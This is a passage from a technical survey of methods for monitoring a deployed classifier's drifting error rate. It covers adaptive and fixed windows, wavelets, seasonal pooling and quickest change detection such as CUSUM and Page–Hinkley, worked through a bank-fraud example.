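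2. It follows that bias(k) is at most 2·drift(k). Two averages can differ by no more than their combined drift and noise. The method subtracts the noise, and the shorter window's drift is no larger than the longer one's.
3. Let s be the chosen window and k a shorter one. By the definition of the bias estimate, a(s) and a(k) differ by at most bias(s) + noise(s) + noise(k). Because s has the lowest score, bias(s) + noise(s) is at most bias(k) + noise(k). Adding the distance from a(k) to the current error rate gives at most 3·[drift(k) + noise(k)].
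4. If k is longer than s, then drift(s) is at most drift(k). Also, noise(s) is no larger than the score of s, which is no larger than the score of k. The error is again at most 3·[drift(k) + noise(k)].

The remaining step replaces the sample variance with the true variance. Drift inflates the sample variance because the sample then mixes outcomes from periods with different error rates. Accounting for this inflation adds the factor 3·√L in front of drift(k).

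If the error rate jumped K periods ago and has been stable since, drift(K) is zero. The estimate is then about as good as one from n(K) independent outcomes, even though the method doesn't take the time of the jump as an input. If the error rate moves by at most Δ per outcome, the inequality gives an error of order Δ^(1/3), and the method doesn't need the value of Δ either.

These results give only orders of magnitude, and the constants are large. In the example, K is 2, n(K) is 2,048 and L is 6.87, so the bound is 19.9 percentage points. Someone who knew the date of the jump could give the usual 95% margin of 1.7 points. The full-history average of 8.75% is 11.25 points too low, so even its error is within the bound.

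### Preprints and house prices

Han and colleagues tested the method on two real data sets, but for a different task, choosing the best of several candidate models in each period. They compared models in pairs by applying the adaptive window to the difference between the two models' losses, and the winner of each pair advanced in a knockout tournament. They compared this procedure with choosing the model with the lowest average loss over a fixed window of 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 periods.

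The first data set covers 118,883 machine-learning preprints on arXiv over 200 weeks. The task was to estimate the share of each week's preprints that concerned deep learning, judged by words in the abstract. The candidate models were averages over training windows of different lengths, and only five preprints a week were available for choosing among them. The second data set contains 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai over 192 months. Here the candidates were random forests and boosted trees that predicted the logarithm of the price, each trained on five different stretches of history. The results are averages over 20 runs.

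| How the model was chosen | Preprints, excess risk (×10⁻³) | House prices, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive window | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| Fixed window of 1 | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| Fixed window of 4 | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| Fixed window of 16 | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| Fixed window of 64 | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| Fixed window of 256 | 1.9 | 0.095 |

The excess risk is a squared error, so 2.4 × 10⁻³ corresponds to a typical error of about 4.9 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for the window of 64 and 8.2 for the window of 1. The share of deep learning changed slowly and the house prices changed abruptly, so long windows did well on the first and badly on the second. The adaptive window was not the best on either, but it avoided the large errors. A fixed window of 16 did as well as the adaptive window on both, to the precision given, though nobody could have known that beforehand.

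The tests are indirect evidence for a monitor, because they didn't measure how far the estimated losses were from the true ones. Inaccurate estimates of two models' losses do no harm in these tests if they still put the models in the right order. The guarantee also doesn't cover the settings used, because δ′ = 0.1 is larger than the theorem allows and the second noise term is missing.

That second term matters a lot for error rates. Suppose the bank's periods contain only 20 payments each and its error rate is 5%. The latest period will have no errors 36% of the time. Its sample variance is then zero, so without the second term its noise allowance is also zero. This gives the period a score of zero, and no other window can score lower, so the method reports an error rate of 0%. The settings that gave the right answer in the table would therefore be unsafe when batches are small and errors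 are rare.

### Doubling the window

Hanneke and Yang had asked whether a learner could choose its window well without knowing the drift. Mazzetto and Upfal answered this open question with a method that starts with a window of one outcome and keeps doubling it. Before going from r to 2r outcomes, the method compares the averages over the two windows, and it stops at r if they differ by more than 4·S(r), where S(r) is a bound on the noise that shrinks roughly like 1/√r. This comparison checks whether the harm from the older data could outweigh the gain from halving the noise variance, without estimating the drift itself.

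With high probability, the error is within a constant factor of the best compromise between noise and drift. Not knowing the drift adds a term of order √(ln ln r / r), because the method tries only windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Mazzetto and Upfal also prove that this is essentially the best possible. For any learner, there is a drifting stream on which its error is at least of the order of that compromise, with probability at least 1/8.

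An adaptive window can do much better than a window based on the worst possible drift. Suppose the error rate alternates between 9% and 11% from one payment to the next. It moves by two percentage points at every step, so the rule W = Δ^(−2/3) gives a window of about 14 payments. But every past error rate is within two points of the current one, so the doubling method can use the whole history, whose average of 10% is always one point off.

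The constants are again a problem. With S(r) taken from Hoeffding's inequality for a single model and δ set to 5%, the threshold 4·S(r) is 52 percentage points at r = 1,024. But after a jump from 5% to 20%, the averages over r and 2r outcomes can differ by at most 7.5 points. If the jump came after 100,000 payments, the bank would have to wait for about 58,000 more before the method stopped doubling early.

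Mazzetto later replaced the fixed noise bound with one estimated from the data. This helps a lot for distributions over many values, such as the products people buy from an online shop, but makes little difference when each prediction is simply right or wrong. In that case, the estimated complexity term is proportional to √p + √(1−p), which falls only from 1.41 to 1.20 as the error rate p drops from 50% to 5%. The standard deviation that Han and colleagues use falls by more than half over the same range.

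### Estimating without a window

*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses wavelets, which split a sequence into patterns of different lengths. With Haar wavelets, the simplest kind, one number describes the overall average, and each of the others describes the difference between two neighbouring stretches of equal length. The method computes these numbers, moves each one towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero, and rebuilds the sequence from the results. The last value of the rebuilt sequence is the estimate of the current level.

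Only about log₂(n) + 1 of the numbers affect that last value. For 8,192 outcomes, it is the sum of

- the average of all 8,192,
- the average of the last 4,096 minus the average of all 8,192,
- the average of the last 2,048 minus the average of the last 4,096,

and so on down to single outcomes. Without any shrinking, the sum is just the latest outcome. Shrinking removes the differences that look like noise, and these are mostly the ones between short stretches. If it removed all differences below a certain length and left everything else alone, the result would be an ordinary window average. In general, it keeps part of each large difference, so no single window length describes the estimate.

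With Haar wavelets, the error bound has the same form as Mazzetto and Upfal's, except for an extra factor of order log n. For 8,192 outcomes and δ = 5%, the full multiplier is about 180. If the last 2,048 outcomes come from a stable period, the estimated error rate is wrong by at most 199 percentage points under this bound, which is uninformative because two error rates can't differ by more than 100 points.

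We can apply all the methods to the 8,192 outcomes from the eight periods of the earlier example. The true current error rate is 20%, and δ is 5% throughout.

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Full-history average | 8.75% |
| ADWIN | 18% to 20% |
| Han and colleagues, theorem's settings | 15% |
| Han and colleagues, experiments' settings | 20% |
| Mazzetto and Upfal | 8.75% |
| Haar wavelets | 7.8% |

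ADWIN may keep up to about 310 payments from before the jump, too few to produce a significant difference, so its estimate can be as low as 18%. It does better here than the other methods with their proven settings, partly because it compares old payments directly with new ones. The others compare a long window with a shorter one inside it, and the new payments in both windows dilute the difference. The wavelet estimate is below the full-history average because the method also shrinks the overall average. Many users of wavelets don't shrink the overall average, and the estimate would then rise to 11.4%.

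Baby and colleagues measured the error of the estimate itself, which the Dubai and preprint tests did not. They added noise to two artificial signals, used each method to estimate the current value at 500 points in time, and averaged the squared errors over five trials. One signal, called Doppler, is a smooth wave whose frequency changes. The other jumps between 0 and 1 at random. The table shows results when the methods were not given the size of the noise. "Smooth wavelets" are Daubechies wavelets, which can represent a bend or a slope with fewer numbers than Haar wavelets.

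| Signal and noise | Mazzetto and Upfal | Han and colleagues | Haar wavelets | Smooth wavelets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doppler, noise up to ±0.2 | 0.512 | 0.384 | 0.053 | 0.020 |
| Doppler, noise up to ±1 | 0.514 | 0.407 | 0.088 | 0.129 |
| Random jumps, noise up to ±0.2 | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.243 | 0.188 |
| Random jumps, noise up to ±1 | 0.219 | 0.211 | 0.289 | 0.307 |

On the smooth wave, the wavelets were far better. The error of the doubling method hardly depended on the noise, which suggests that nearly all of the error was bias from windows that were too long. Baby and colleagues used the constants the theory recommends, which probably allowed very few early stops with only 500 observations.

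On the random jumps, the two window methods did slightly better than the wavelets when the noise was large, but none of these results is good. If the signal is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, always answering 0.5 would give a mean squared error of 0.25.

They also repeated the Dubai test with less data for choosing among models. When only 1% of each month's sales was available for this, the Haar wavelets led to an error of 0.0722 and the adaptive window to 0.0790. With 5%, the adaptive window did slightly better, with 0.0719 against 0.0736. The smooth wavelets did worse than the Haar wavelets in both cases, probably because house prices moved in steps. Wavelet users don't have to pick a window length, but they still have to guess the shape of the drift to choose a wavelet.

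### What adaptivity costs

In the theorems, not knowing the drift increases the error by only a logarithmic factor. This factor arises because a method with many windows to choose from will sometimes pick one because its noise happened to make it look good. *Adaptive Derivative Estimation via Stein's Unbiased Risk* (2026) puts the extra error at order √(ln K) when the noise is normally distributed and the method chooses among K windows by estimating each one's error. For some signals, no rule of this type can avoid the extra error. With 100,000 outcomes, √(ln K) is 3.4 if every length is a candidate and 1.7 if only the 17 powers of two are.

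In practice, a larger drawback is that the methods need strong evidence before they discard any data. This favours long windows, sometimes deliberately. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) uses the longest window that isn't significantly worse than any shorter one, on the principle that a stable estimate is preferable unless it is clearly wrong. That may suit an investor who wants steady forecasts, but a bank that wants to catch fraud may prefer a looser threshold, even if it brings more false alarms. The bank can loosen the threshold by changing δ, but the effect is small. Lowering the confidence level from 95% to 80% changes the thresholds only slightly because δ appears inside a logarithm.

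All the guarantees above for estimating an error rate also assume independence. Bifet and Gavaldà require each item to be independent of the others, although they call ADWIN free of assumptions and of parameters other than δ. Han and colleagues assume independence both within and between periods, and Baby and colleagues assume independent noise.

The road-sign camera, whose errors come in runs around a constant long-run rate, shows what happens otherwise. With 10,000 frames in the window and δ = 5%, ADWIN's threshold for a cut in the middle is 5.2 percentage points. If the frames were independent, the difference between the two halves would have a standard deviation of 0.6 points and would practically never reach the threshold. For the camera, the standard deviation is 2.6 points, so this one cut gives a false alarm about 5% of the time, and ADWIN tests thousands of others. It would keep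 throwing away frames that an estimate of the long-run rate needs. (If the operator wants to know how the camera is doing in today's fog, some of those cuts are useful.)

*Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) describes a method that tries several windows on one part of the data and keeps the one that performs best on another. Its oracle inequality for dependent data shows that, on average, the result is nearly as good as with the best window. But the inequality applies to intervals for predicting the next observation, so monitoring would require a similar result for the error rate.

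Widening the noise allowances by √κ would be a simpler way to account for dependence, but κ can be measured only after removing the drift from the data, and finding that drift with an adaptive window requires knowing κ.

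## Seasonal change

A window always covers the latest outcomes, whether its length is fixed or adaptive. If the error rate follows a daily cycle, these may be the wrong outcomes to average, because the rate at 3 p.m. can be closer to yesterday's 3 p.m. rate than to this morning's.

Suppose the bank's classifier handles 1,000 payments a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, and its error rate swings between 5% and 15%:

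p(t) = 0.10 + 0.05·sin(2πt/P), with period P = 1,000

The outcomes are again independent. The expected full-history average is exactly 10%, the mean of the cycle, after every whole day. It is higher within a day because the high-error half of the cycle comes first and produces about 16 more errors (0.05·P/π) than a constant rate of 10% would, which the low-error half then offsets. The extra errors raise the average by 3.2 percentage points after half a day, but by only 0.15 points after ten and a half days.

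With a yearly cycle of the same size, this bias lasts much longer. If the bank starts using the model at the start of the bad half-year, the expected average is 13.2% after six months, 10% after 12 and 11.1% after 18. Even after the average settles, the current error rate is typically 3.5 points away from it, and 5 points away at the extremes.

### How a window flattens a cycle

Take two outcomes that lie j steps before and j steps after the middle of a window. Their average deviation from 10% is the deviation at the middle multiplied by cos(2πj/P). Each pair therefore shrinks the swing without changing its timing, and the expected estimate is a smaller copy of the cycle, delayed by (W−1)/2 steps. Adding up the cosines gives the factor by which the swing shrinks:

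window: sin(πW/P) / (W·sin(π/P))

For a fading average that has run for a long time, the corresponding factor is

fading average: (1−α) / √(1 − 2α·cos(2π/P) + α²)

and the delay is (P/2π)·arctan[α·sin(2π/P) / (1 − α·cos(2π/P))] steps. The table compares windows with fading averages of the same variance.

| W | Expected estimate, window | Delay, window | Matching α | Expected estimate, fading | Delay, fading | Standard deviation |
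|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.1% to 14.9% | 1.2 hours | 0.980 | 5.2% to 14.8% | 1.2 hours | 3.0 points |
| 250 | 5.5% to 14.5% | 3.0 hours | 0.992 | 6.1% to 13.9% | 2.5 hours | 1.9 points |
| 500 | 6.8% to 13.2% | 6.0 hours | 0.996 | 7.3% to 12.7% | 3.8 hours | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | always 10.0% | none visible | 0.998 | 8.5% to 11.5% | 4.8 hours | 0.9 points |

The one-day window has an expected estimate of 10% at every hour. The expected estimate stays constant for a daily cycle of any shape, because the window always contains each hour exactly once. The operator sees a flat line and can't tell that the classifier gets about one payment in seven wrong at the peak. A longer window isn't always flatter, since the estimate from a window of a day and a half still shows about a fifth of the swing. The fading average never removes the cycle completely, and the small wave that remains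 peaks almost five hours late.

A half-day window shows some of the cycle but can be further from the true rate than a one-day window. Its estimate lags the true rate by a quarter of the cycle, so it is near its highest when the true rate has already fallen back to average. At its worst, the estimate is 5.9 points off, while the one-day window's expected estimate is at most 5.0 points off.

Balancing noise against lag as before gives a best window of about 150 outcomes, with a typical error of 2.9 points. Always estimating 10%, regardless of the data, would give a typical error of 3.5 points, so even the best window is only a little better.

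### Alarms at the same time every day

A short window also causes frequent false alarms. If the bank wants a warning when the estimate exceeds 13%, the expected estimate from a window of 100 is above that level for about seven hours of every normal day. With a one-day window, 13% is more than three standard deviations above normal, so false alarms are rare. The one-day window hides the daily cycle, which is useful if the bank mainly wants to know whether the daily average has changed.

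Laub, El Karoui and colleagues (2020), in *Quickest detection in practice in presence of seasonality*, show that an alarm that ignores a cycle can go off far more often than intended. They used half-hourly counts of calls to a French insurer's call centre, which is busy on weekdays and quiet on Saturdays. Their alarm, CUSUM, keeps a running sum that rises with each call and falls at a rate set by the expected number of calls, but never below zero. They set it to detect a 20% increase in the call rate and chose a threshold that should produce about one false alarm a year. When they assumed a constant expected rate, the alarm went off nearly every week, and the sum was above the threshold about 80% of the time.

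The researchers then let the expected number of calls depend on the date, the month, the day of the week, the time of day and whether the day followed a holiday. This removed the alarms caused by regular calendar patterns. The new alarm caught a real surge in October 2018 early enough for managers to react, but more often it went off during a brief surge that ended before extra staff could have arrived.

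### Pooling the same hour on different days

When the period is known, the bank can average outcomes from the same phase of earlier cycles. It can keep 24 estimates, one for each hour of the day, and base each on the last 30 days, which splits the 30,000 outcomes into about 1,250 per estimate. The standard deviation of an estimate is then about 1.0 point when the error rate is highest and 0.6 points when it is lowest. The hourly average misses changes of up to 1.3 points within an hour, but the estimates are typically off by only about 0.9 points, less than a third of the typical error with the best window.

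An estimate from the latest hour alone uses only about 42 outcomes and has a standard deviation of 5.5 points at the peak. Pooling adds outcomes from similar conditions without including the rest of the day. If the bank also knew that the cycle was a sine wave, it could fit one to all 30,000 outcomes and reduce the typical error to about 0.3 points. However, a wrong guess about the shape would add a bias that more data wouldn't remove.

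The method works only if the bank knows the period. If Mondays differ from Sundays, the true period is a week, and there are 168 hourly estimates with about 179 outcomes each. Their standard deviation at an error rate of 10% is 2.2 points, which cancels much of the gain. The cycle's timing must also stay fixed. If the bank's computers stay on universal time when the clocks change, customers' habits shift by an hour relative to the hourly estimates, which are then wrong by up to 1.3 points.

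Laub and colleagues tested a change in pattern by moving the morning's calls to the afternoon on every third Tuesday. The alarm went off on each of these Tuesdays. After they refitted the baseline to the new pattern, the alarm stayed quiet unless something else happened. A seasonal baseline therefore needs updating when habits change, but updating it also makes whatever has been happening count as normal, including a fault that recurs every third Tuesday.

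Some conditions, such as movable holidays, recur without a fixed period, so pooling outcomes by calendar phase does not help. A monitor that records the condition can pool outcomes by condition instead, as the call-centre baseline did with days after a holiday.

### Trends and jumps on top of a cycle

Pooling over 30 days makes the estimates lag behind changes in the error rate. If the error rate at every hour of the day rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, estimates from the previous 30 days are about 1.5 points too low. If it jumps by 10 points overnight, the estimates have risen by only 1 point after three days. A one-day window would have caught up after the first day.

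The bank can combine the two by subtracting the pooled error rate for that hour from each outcome, then averaging the differences over a recent window. This removes the normal cycle, so the window can be short without raising an alarm every afternoon. With 250 outcomes, the average difference has a standard deviation of about 2 points, and a 10-point jump is clear within six hours. Adding the average difference to the pooled rate gives an estimate of the current error rate.

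This works if the change is the same at every hour. If a new kind of fraud occurs only at night, the high differences from the night are still in the window in the morning, so the morning estimate is too high. An alarm on the differences also has to go off fairly soon, because the pooled rates include another thirtieth of the jump each day, and after a month the new error rate looks normal.

Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of same-phase comparison, using customers' activity instead of classifiers' errors. Under a common rule, a customer is in decline if activity over the next six months is at most half the activity of the previous six. For a seasonal customer, this rule can compare a winter with a summer. Their alternative compares the next six months with the same six months one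 year earlier.

In artificial data without any real declines, the common rule reported almost none when activity wasn't seasonal, but it wrongly reported a decline in 27.3% of cases when the busiest month had nine times the activity of the quietest. The year-over-year rule never did so in more than 0.03% of cases. Among the larger customers of a business-to-business marketplace, the share labelled as declining ranged from 3.9% in April to 9.1% in November under the common rule, and stayed between 7.1% and 8.6% under the year-over-year rule. Half of the declines under the common rule weren't declines under the year-over-year rule. That isn't a false-alarm rate, because some of these customers had really fallen back from recent growth. Switching to the year-over-year rule cut the list of customers that managers had to contact from 119 to 79.

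They also tried removing the season first, as the bank's combined method does, by estimating a separate monthly pattern for each customer. This worked perfectly in the artificial data, where the pattern never changed. On the marketplace's data and on Walmart sales, it left two to more than three times as much variation between calendar months as the year-over-year rule did. It also needed 30 months of data before the first label, while the year-over-year rule needed 18. Estimating a whole seasonal pattern seems to require more stability than comparing one period with the same period a year earlier.

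Growth also caused problems for the year-over-year rule. In artificial data with a strong season and growth of 1% a month, the rule found 70% of the real declines, while the common rule found 86%. Activity had been lower a year earlier, so a customer had to fall further to count as declining. The same problem would affect the error rate of an improving model, because a new fault could raise the rate without taking it above last year's level. One unusual period in the previous year can also distort up to six months of labels.

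### A season that returns once a year

With only one year of data, the bank can't separate seasonal effects from other changes. If errors rise in December, the cause may be Christmas shopping or a new kind of fraud that will still be there in March. A second December helps, but it gives only one comparison, and either year could be unusual. Laub and colleagues had less than a year of half-hourly call data before their test period, so they had to estimate the monthly pattern from a longer series of daily counts.

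A 30-day window uses no outcomes from last December, and the matching fading average gives all outcomes more than a year old a combined share of only about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ of the weight. Earlier winters therefore have almost no effect on a recency-weighted estimate, so it lags behind the rise in the error rate each winter just as it did the first time.

The bank has little to gain from last year's data, because a yearly cycle between 5% and 15% moves so slowly that a window of 7,000 payments follows it with a typical error of 0.4 points. This window also covers exactly one week, so daily and weekly cycles cancel out. A small merchant with ten payments a day has more to gain. The best window for the same yearly cycle is then about 360 payments, or 36 days, and the typical error is 1.9 points. Outcomes from the same 36 days in five earlier years would reduce the standard deviation to 0.7 points if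 the season and the model had stayed the same for five years, which is a strong assumption.

Same-phase pooling, which averages data from the same point in each cycle, is most useful for short cycles. The error rate changes too quickly within these cycles for a windowed estimate to track, and a month of data contains 30 daily cycles to average. Yearly cycles are easier to track without pooling, and few monitors have enough years of data to pool.

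### Error estimates on real time series

Real time series mix cycles with trends, jumps and dependence. Several studies have compared ways of estimating a forecasting model's error on such data. They test how well each method estimates the average error over a future period, so they don't directly show how well an estimate tracks the error rate at a particular hour.

Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared 11 methods on 62 real series, including solar radiation, river flows and bicycle rentals. They used the first 70% of each series to estimate a model's error, then retrained the model on that part and measured its actual error on the remaining 30%. The methods included

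- cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part a model trained on the others, with or without shuffling the observations first,
- holdout, which trains on an early stretch and tests on a later one, either once or at ten random points in the series, and
- prequential estimates, made one observation or one block at a time.

On the 31 non-stationary series, the two kinds of holdout came closest to the actual error by average rank, and shuffled cross-validation was among the worst. Shuffled cross-validation ranked first on the 31 stationary series. The final version of the study, published in 2020, covered 174 series, and repeated holdout again did best on the 77 that were non-stationary. But on the 97 stationary series, shuffled cross-validation was among the worst, and cross-validation with unshuffled blocks did best. The advantage of repeated holdout on non-stationary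 data therefore looks more reliable than the ranking on stationary data.

The final version also found that prequential estimates tended to be too low when the model was updated after every observation. This is probably because the model had always just trained on the preceding observation, whereas the model in the final test was never updated. Among the prequential methods, training on all past blocks gave better estimates than training on only the latest block. This sliding window limited only the training data, and the average still included all past errors, so the result isn't evidence against forgetting old errors.

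The studies provide little evidence about yearly seasons. The solar radiation series, for example, runs from late April to late August 2016. The first 70% ends around 21 July, so the methods had to predict late-summer errors from spring and early-summer data. Reweighting those months cannot show what August is like. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič included one artificial seasonal process, which is stationary and modelled on monthly accidental deaths in the United States. In 1,000 repetitions with 200 values each, the methods' average ranks were close together.

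An operator who only wants to choose the best model may not need an accurate error estimate. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, used ten estimation methods to choose among 50 models on 3,111 series. The methods picked the best model only 7% to 10% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice. But the chosen model's error was typically only 0.28% to 0.58% higher, in relative terms, than the best model's. A single holdout was the worst method, and shuffled cross-validation was nearly as good as the best. On the 371 series with fewer than 1,000 observations, the gap between the chosen model's error and the best model's rose to between 1.2% and 2.3%.

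These studies trained a separate model for each series. Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026), in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, instead studied neural networks that learn from many series at once. They tested ten architectures on 11 data sets containing 5,776 series, and measured forecast errors relative to those of a seasonal forecast that repeats the value from the previous cycle. They compared errors on later values of the training series with errors on later values of series not used in training.

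In the main experiment, 30% of the series in the final test were new to the network. Testing on the training series gave more accurate error estimates, which were off by 0.109 on average, compared with 0.120 to 0.141 for the six methods that tested on unseen series. But it led to worse choices of network, with an average error of 0.883, compared with 0.857 to 0.877 for the other methods. When the final test contained no new series, testing on the training series also led to the best choices, with an average error of 0.849. As with the hours of the day, past errors were a better guide to choosing a model when they came from conditions like those the model would face.

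## Abrupt shifts compared with slow drift

Right after a sudden jump in the error rate, the monitor has almost no outcomes from conditions like the current ones. This is the main reason to think that abrupt shifts are harder to track than slow or seasonal change. To test the claim, suppose the bank's error rate rises from 5% to 20% in three different ways, and the bank follows it each time with a window of 1,000 payments. The rate rises in a single step, in a straight line over 10,000 payments, or as half of a cycle that lasts 10,000 payments. The formulas from the earlier sections give these lag biases:

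| How the rate rises | Largest lag bias | Sum of lag biases | Sum of squared lag biases | Payments with a lag bias above half a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one step | 15.0 points | 74.9 | 7.5 | 966 |
| In a straight line | 0.75 points | 74.9 | 0.55 | about 9,760 |
| As half of a cycle | 2.3 points | 74.1 | 1.4 | about 4,310 |

(The sums count 15 points as 0.15. The last row covers the half-cycle in which the estimate is too low, which starts about 330 payments after the rate begins to rise.)

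The largest bias is 20 times as large for the jump as for the straight line, but the summed bias is practically the same. If the bank used each estimate as the probability that the next payment would be an error, its predictions would add up to about 75 errors too few in all three cases.

The sums agree because any rise is equivalent to a series of small jumps, each of which adds its size times (W−1)/2 to the sum. A total rise of 15 points therefore adds 0.15 × 999/2 = 74.9. The cycle comes out slightly lower because the rate starts to fall before the window fully reflects the last part of the rise. The falling half of the cycle then adds another 74 in the other direction, and the cycle repeats, whereas the jump adds its 75 only once.

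The right comparison depends on how the bank uses the estimate. If it sets money aside for fraud in proportion to the estimate, the shortfalls add up to about the same amount in all three cases. If it uses the estimate to decide whether to switch the classifier off, an error of 15 points can easily lead to the wrong decision, while one of 0.75 points rarely will. Squared bias gives more weight to large errors, and by that measure the jump is about 14 times as bad as the straight line.

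### Why a jump always causes a large error

A shorter window reduces the sum but barely changes the largest bias after a jump. With a window of 100 payments, the sum falls to 7.4 in the first two cases, and the largest bias under the straight line falls to 0.07 points. The largest bias after a jump is still almost 15 points. It disappears after 100 payments instead of 1,000, but the estimate is about three times as noisy from then on.

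No other estimator can avoid the problem. At the moment of the jump, the bank's records are the same as they would be if nothing had changed, so an estimate that is right in one case is 15 points wrong in the other. The bank could report 12.5% and be only 7.5 points wrong either way. But the jump could come on any day, so the bank would have to report 12.5% every day.

The first few outcomes after the jump don't help much in detecting it. Suppose the bank knows exactly when the error rate may have jumped, and decides that it did if it finds two or more errors in the next ten payments. If the rate is still 5%, this rule gives a false alarm 9% of the time. If the rate is now 20%, the rule misses the jump 38% of the time.

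Under slow drift, the bank can rely on the recent past. If the rate rises by 15 points over 10,000 payments, it was at most 1.5 points lower 1,000 payments ago. Under seasonal change, the bank can use the calendar to find which older outcomes are relevant. After an unannounced jump, it can rely on neither the recent past nor the calendar.

Some jumps have a known date, such as the release of new software. The bank can then empty its window at the release, which removes the lag bias but leaves too little data for a good estimate at first. At an error rate of 20%, the estimate's standard deviation is 9 percentage points after 20 payments, 4 after 100 and 1 after 1,600.

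### The limit on detection delay

If the date is unknown, the bank first has to notice the jump. The theory of quickest change detection studies how fast an alarm can do this for a given rate of false alarms. The answer depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how strongly outcomes from a new distribution count as evidence against the old one. For error rates p before the change and q after it, the divergence is

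D = q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p))

Each logarithm compares the probability of an outcome under the new rate with its probability under the old rate. D is the average of these logarithms when the new rate is true, and it is zero only if the rates are equal.

Let γ be the average number of outcomes until a false alarm when nothing changes. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the classical limit, which Lorden and Lai proved for slightly different definitions of delay. When γ is large, no alarm can have an average delay much below

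ln(γ) / D

in the worst case over possible times of the change. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, explains the formula in terms of evidence. Each outcome after the change supplies D units of evidence on average, and an alarm with this false-alarm rate has to collect ln(γ) units before it can go off.

With one false alarm per million outcomes, ln(γ) is 13.8. The table gives the limits for a classifier whose error rate was 5%.

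| New error rate | D | Limit on the delay | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.140 | 99 outcomes | 15 |
| 10% | 0.0207 | 669 outcomes | 33 |
| 6% | 0.00099 | 13,900 outcomes | 139 |

For small changes, D is roughly proportional to the square of the change, so halving the change makes the delay about four times as long and roughly doubles the number of extra errors before the alarm. If all errors are equally harmful, a small deterioration therefore does more harm than a large one before it is detected.

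Accepting more false alarms doesn't speed up detection much. Allowing one per thousand outcomes instead of one per million only halves the limit, because the limit is proportional to the logarithm of γ.

CUSUM, the alarm that the call-centre study used, reaches the limit when false alarms are rare. For a jump in the error rate from 5% to 20%, an error is four times as likely at the new rate as at the old one, so each error adds ln(4) = 1.39 to the running sum. Each correct prediction subtracts 0.17. Before the jump, these changes average −0.09 per payment, which keeps the sum close to its minimum of zero. After the jump, they average +0.14, and the sum reaches 13.8 after about 99 payments. According to Xie and colleagues, a slightly modified version of CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's definition of delay, for every false-alarm rate.

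When this alarm goes off, the average over the last 1,000 payments has typically moved only from 5% to 6.5%. If the operator empties the window at that point, most of the lag bias is gone long before the old payments would have dropped out on their own. The new estimate is likely to be somewhat too high, though, because an alarm tends to go off after a chance run of errors.

CUSUM has an advantage because it is given both error rates in advance. ADWIN, which is given neither, needed about 310 payments in the same example. The theory also assumes that outcomes are independent, and the limit holds only approximately unless false alarms are rare.

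*Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) gives a related lower bound on the delay for a stream of fixed length. It caps the probability of any false alarm during the whole stream, and the delay again grows logarithmically as that cap is tightened. For a stream of a million outcomes and a jump from 5% to 20%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of reacting too late, the bound's leading terms give a delay of at least 43 outcomes. This is lower than 99 because the formula divides by a quantity larger than D, and it doesn't show that any alarm can be that fast.

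Itkin's own experiments show how far a real detector can be from the limit. He tried to detect when a language model starts to make things up, using 33 measurements for each token (a word or part of a word). He estimated D at 3.5, which gives a limit of 1.3 tokens with one false alarm per 100. His best detectors caught fewer than a third of the cases, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. The delay was 56 to 66 tokens on a measure that also accounts for the missed cases.

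Itkin attributes most of the gap to the detector's score, which used less than a quarter of the information in the measurements. The limit may also be too optimistic here, because its formula assumes false alarms are rare and can't be very accurate when it predicts a delay of about one token. Even an 11-token delay is long for users, because made-up passages in these data last about 11 tokens on average and are often over by the time the alarm goes off.

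### The Page–Hinkley test

Unlike CUSUM, the Page–Hinkley test described earlier doesn't need to know the error rates. For inputs x(t), its running sum is

m(t) = m(t−1) + x(t) − x̄(t) − a

where x̄(t) is the average of all inputs so far and a is the allowance. While nothing changes, the sum falls by about a per step. The alarm goes off when m(t) is more than a threshold h above its lowest value so far.

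Gama and colleagues set a to 0.1 and h to 100 in their experiment. When the test's input was the full-history average, it missed the change in seven of the eight combinations of stream and decision tree.

These settings explain much of the failure. Suppose a fixed model's error rate jumps by Δ after n₀ outcomes. Apart from noise, the full-history average then exceeds the average of its own earlier values by

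Δ · (n₀/t) · ln(t/n₀)

This is at most Δ/e, or 37% of the jump, and it reaches that value only when the stream is 2.7 times as long as it was at the jump. With an allowance of 10 points, the sum therefore can't start to rise unless the error rate jumps by more than 27 points. Lowering the threshold h would not fix this.

If the input quickly follows a jump of size Δ, the sum can grow by up to Δ − 0.1 per outcome. Reaching a threshold of 100 then takes at least 2,000 outcomes after a jump of 15 points and at least 250 after one of 50 points. The shortest average delay in the experiment was 486 examples, so the estimate must have been about 31 points above its earlier average, which means the artificial changes were drastic in at least that combination.

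In six of the eight combinations, the average delay stayed below 4,000 examples at every fading factor tested from 0.9970 to 0.9994. The hardest case was a stream called RBF with the simpler tree, which predicts the most common class in each leaf. The average delay in that case grew from 3,632 to 9,818 examples and varied greatly between runs, and the test missed the change in one of ten runs when the fading factor was 0.9990 or higher.

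The other tree can use a naive Bayes classifier in its leaves. The test detected the change faster with this tree on every stream, possibly because the tree was more accurate before the change and its error rate had further to rise. Two monitors with the same settings can therefore have very different detection delays if they track different models.

Gama and colleagues also tried dividing an estimate with a short memory by one with a long memory and using the ratio as the input. This cut the average delays to between 198 and 1,254 examples but was less reliable. One pair of fading factors missed the change in all ten runs of one combination, and one pair of windows gave a false alarm in five of ten runs of another.

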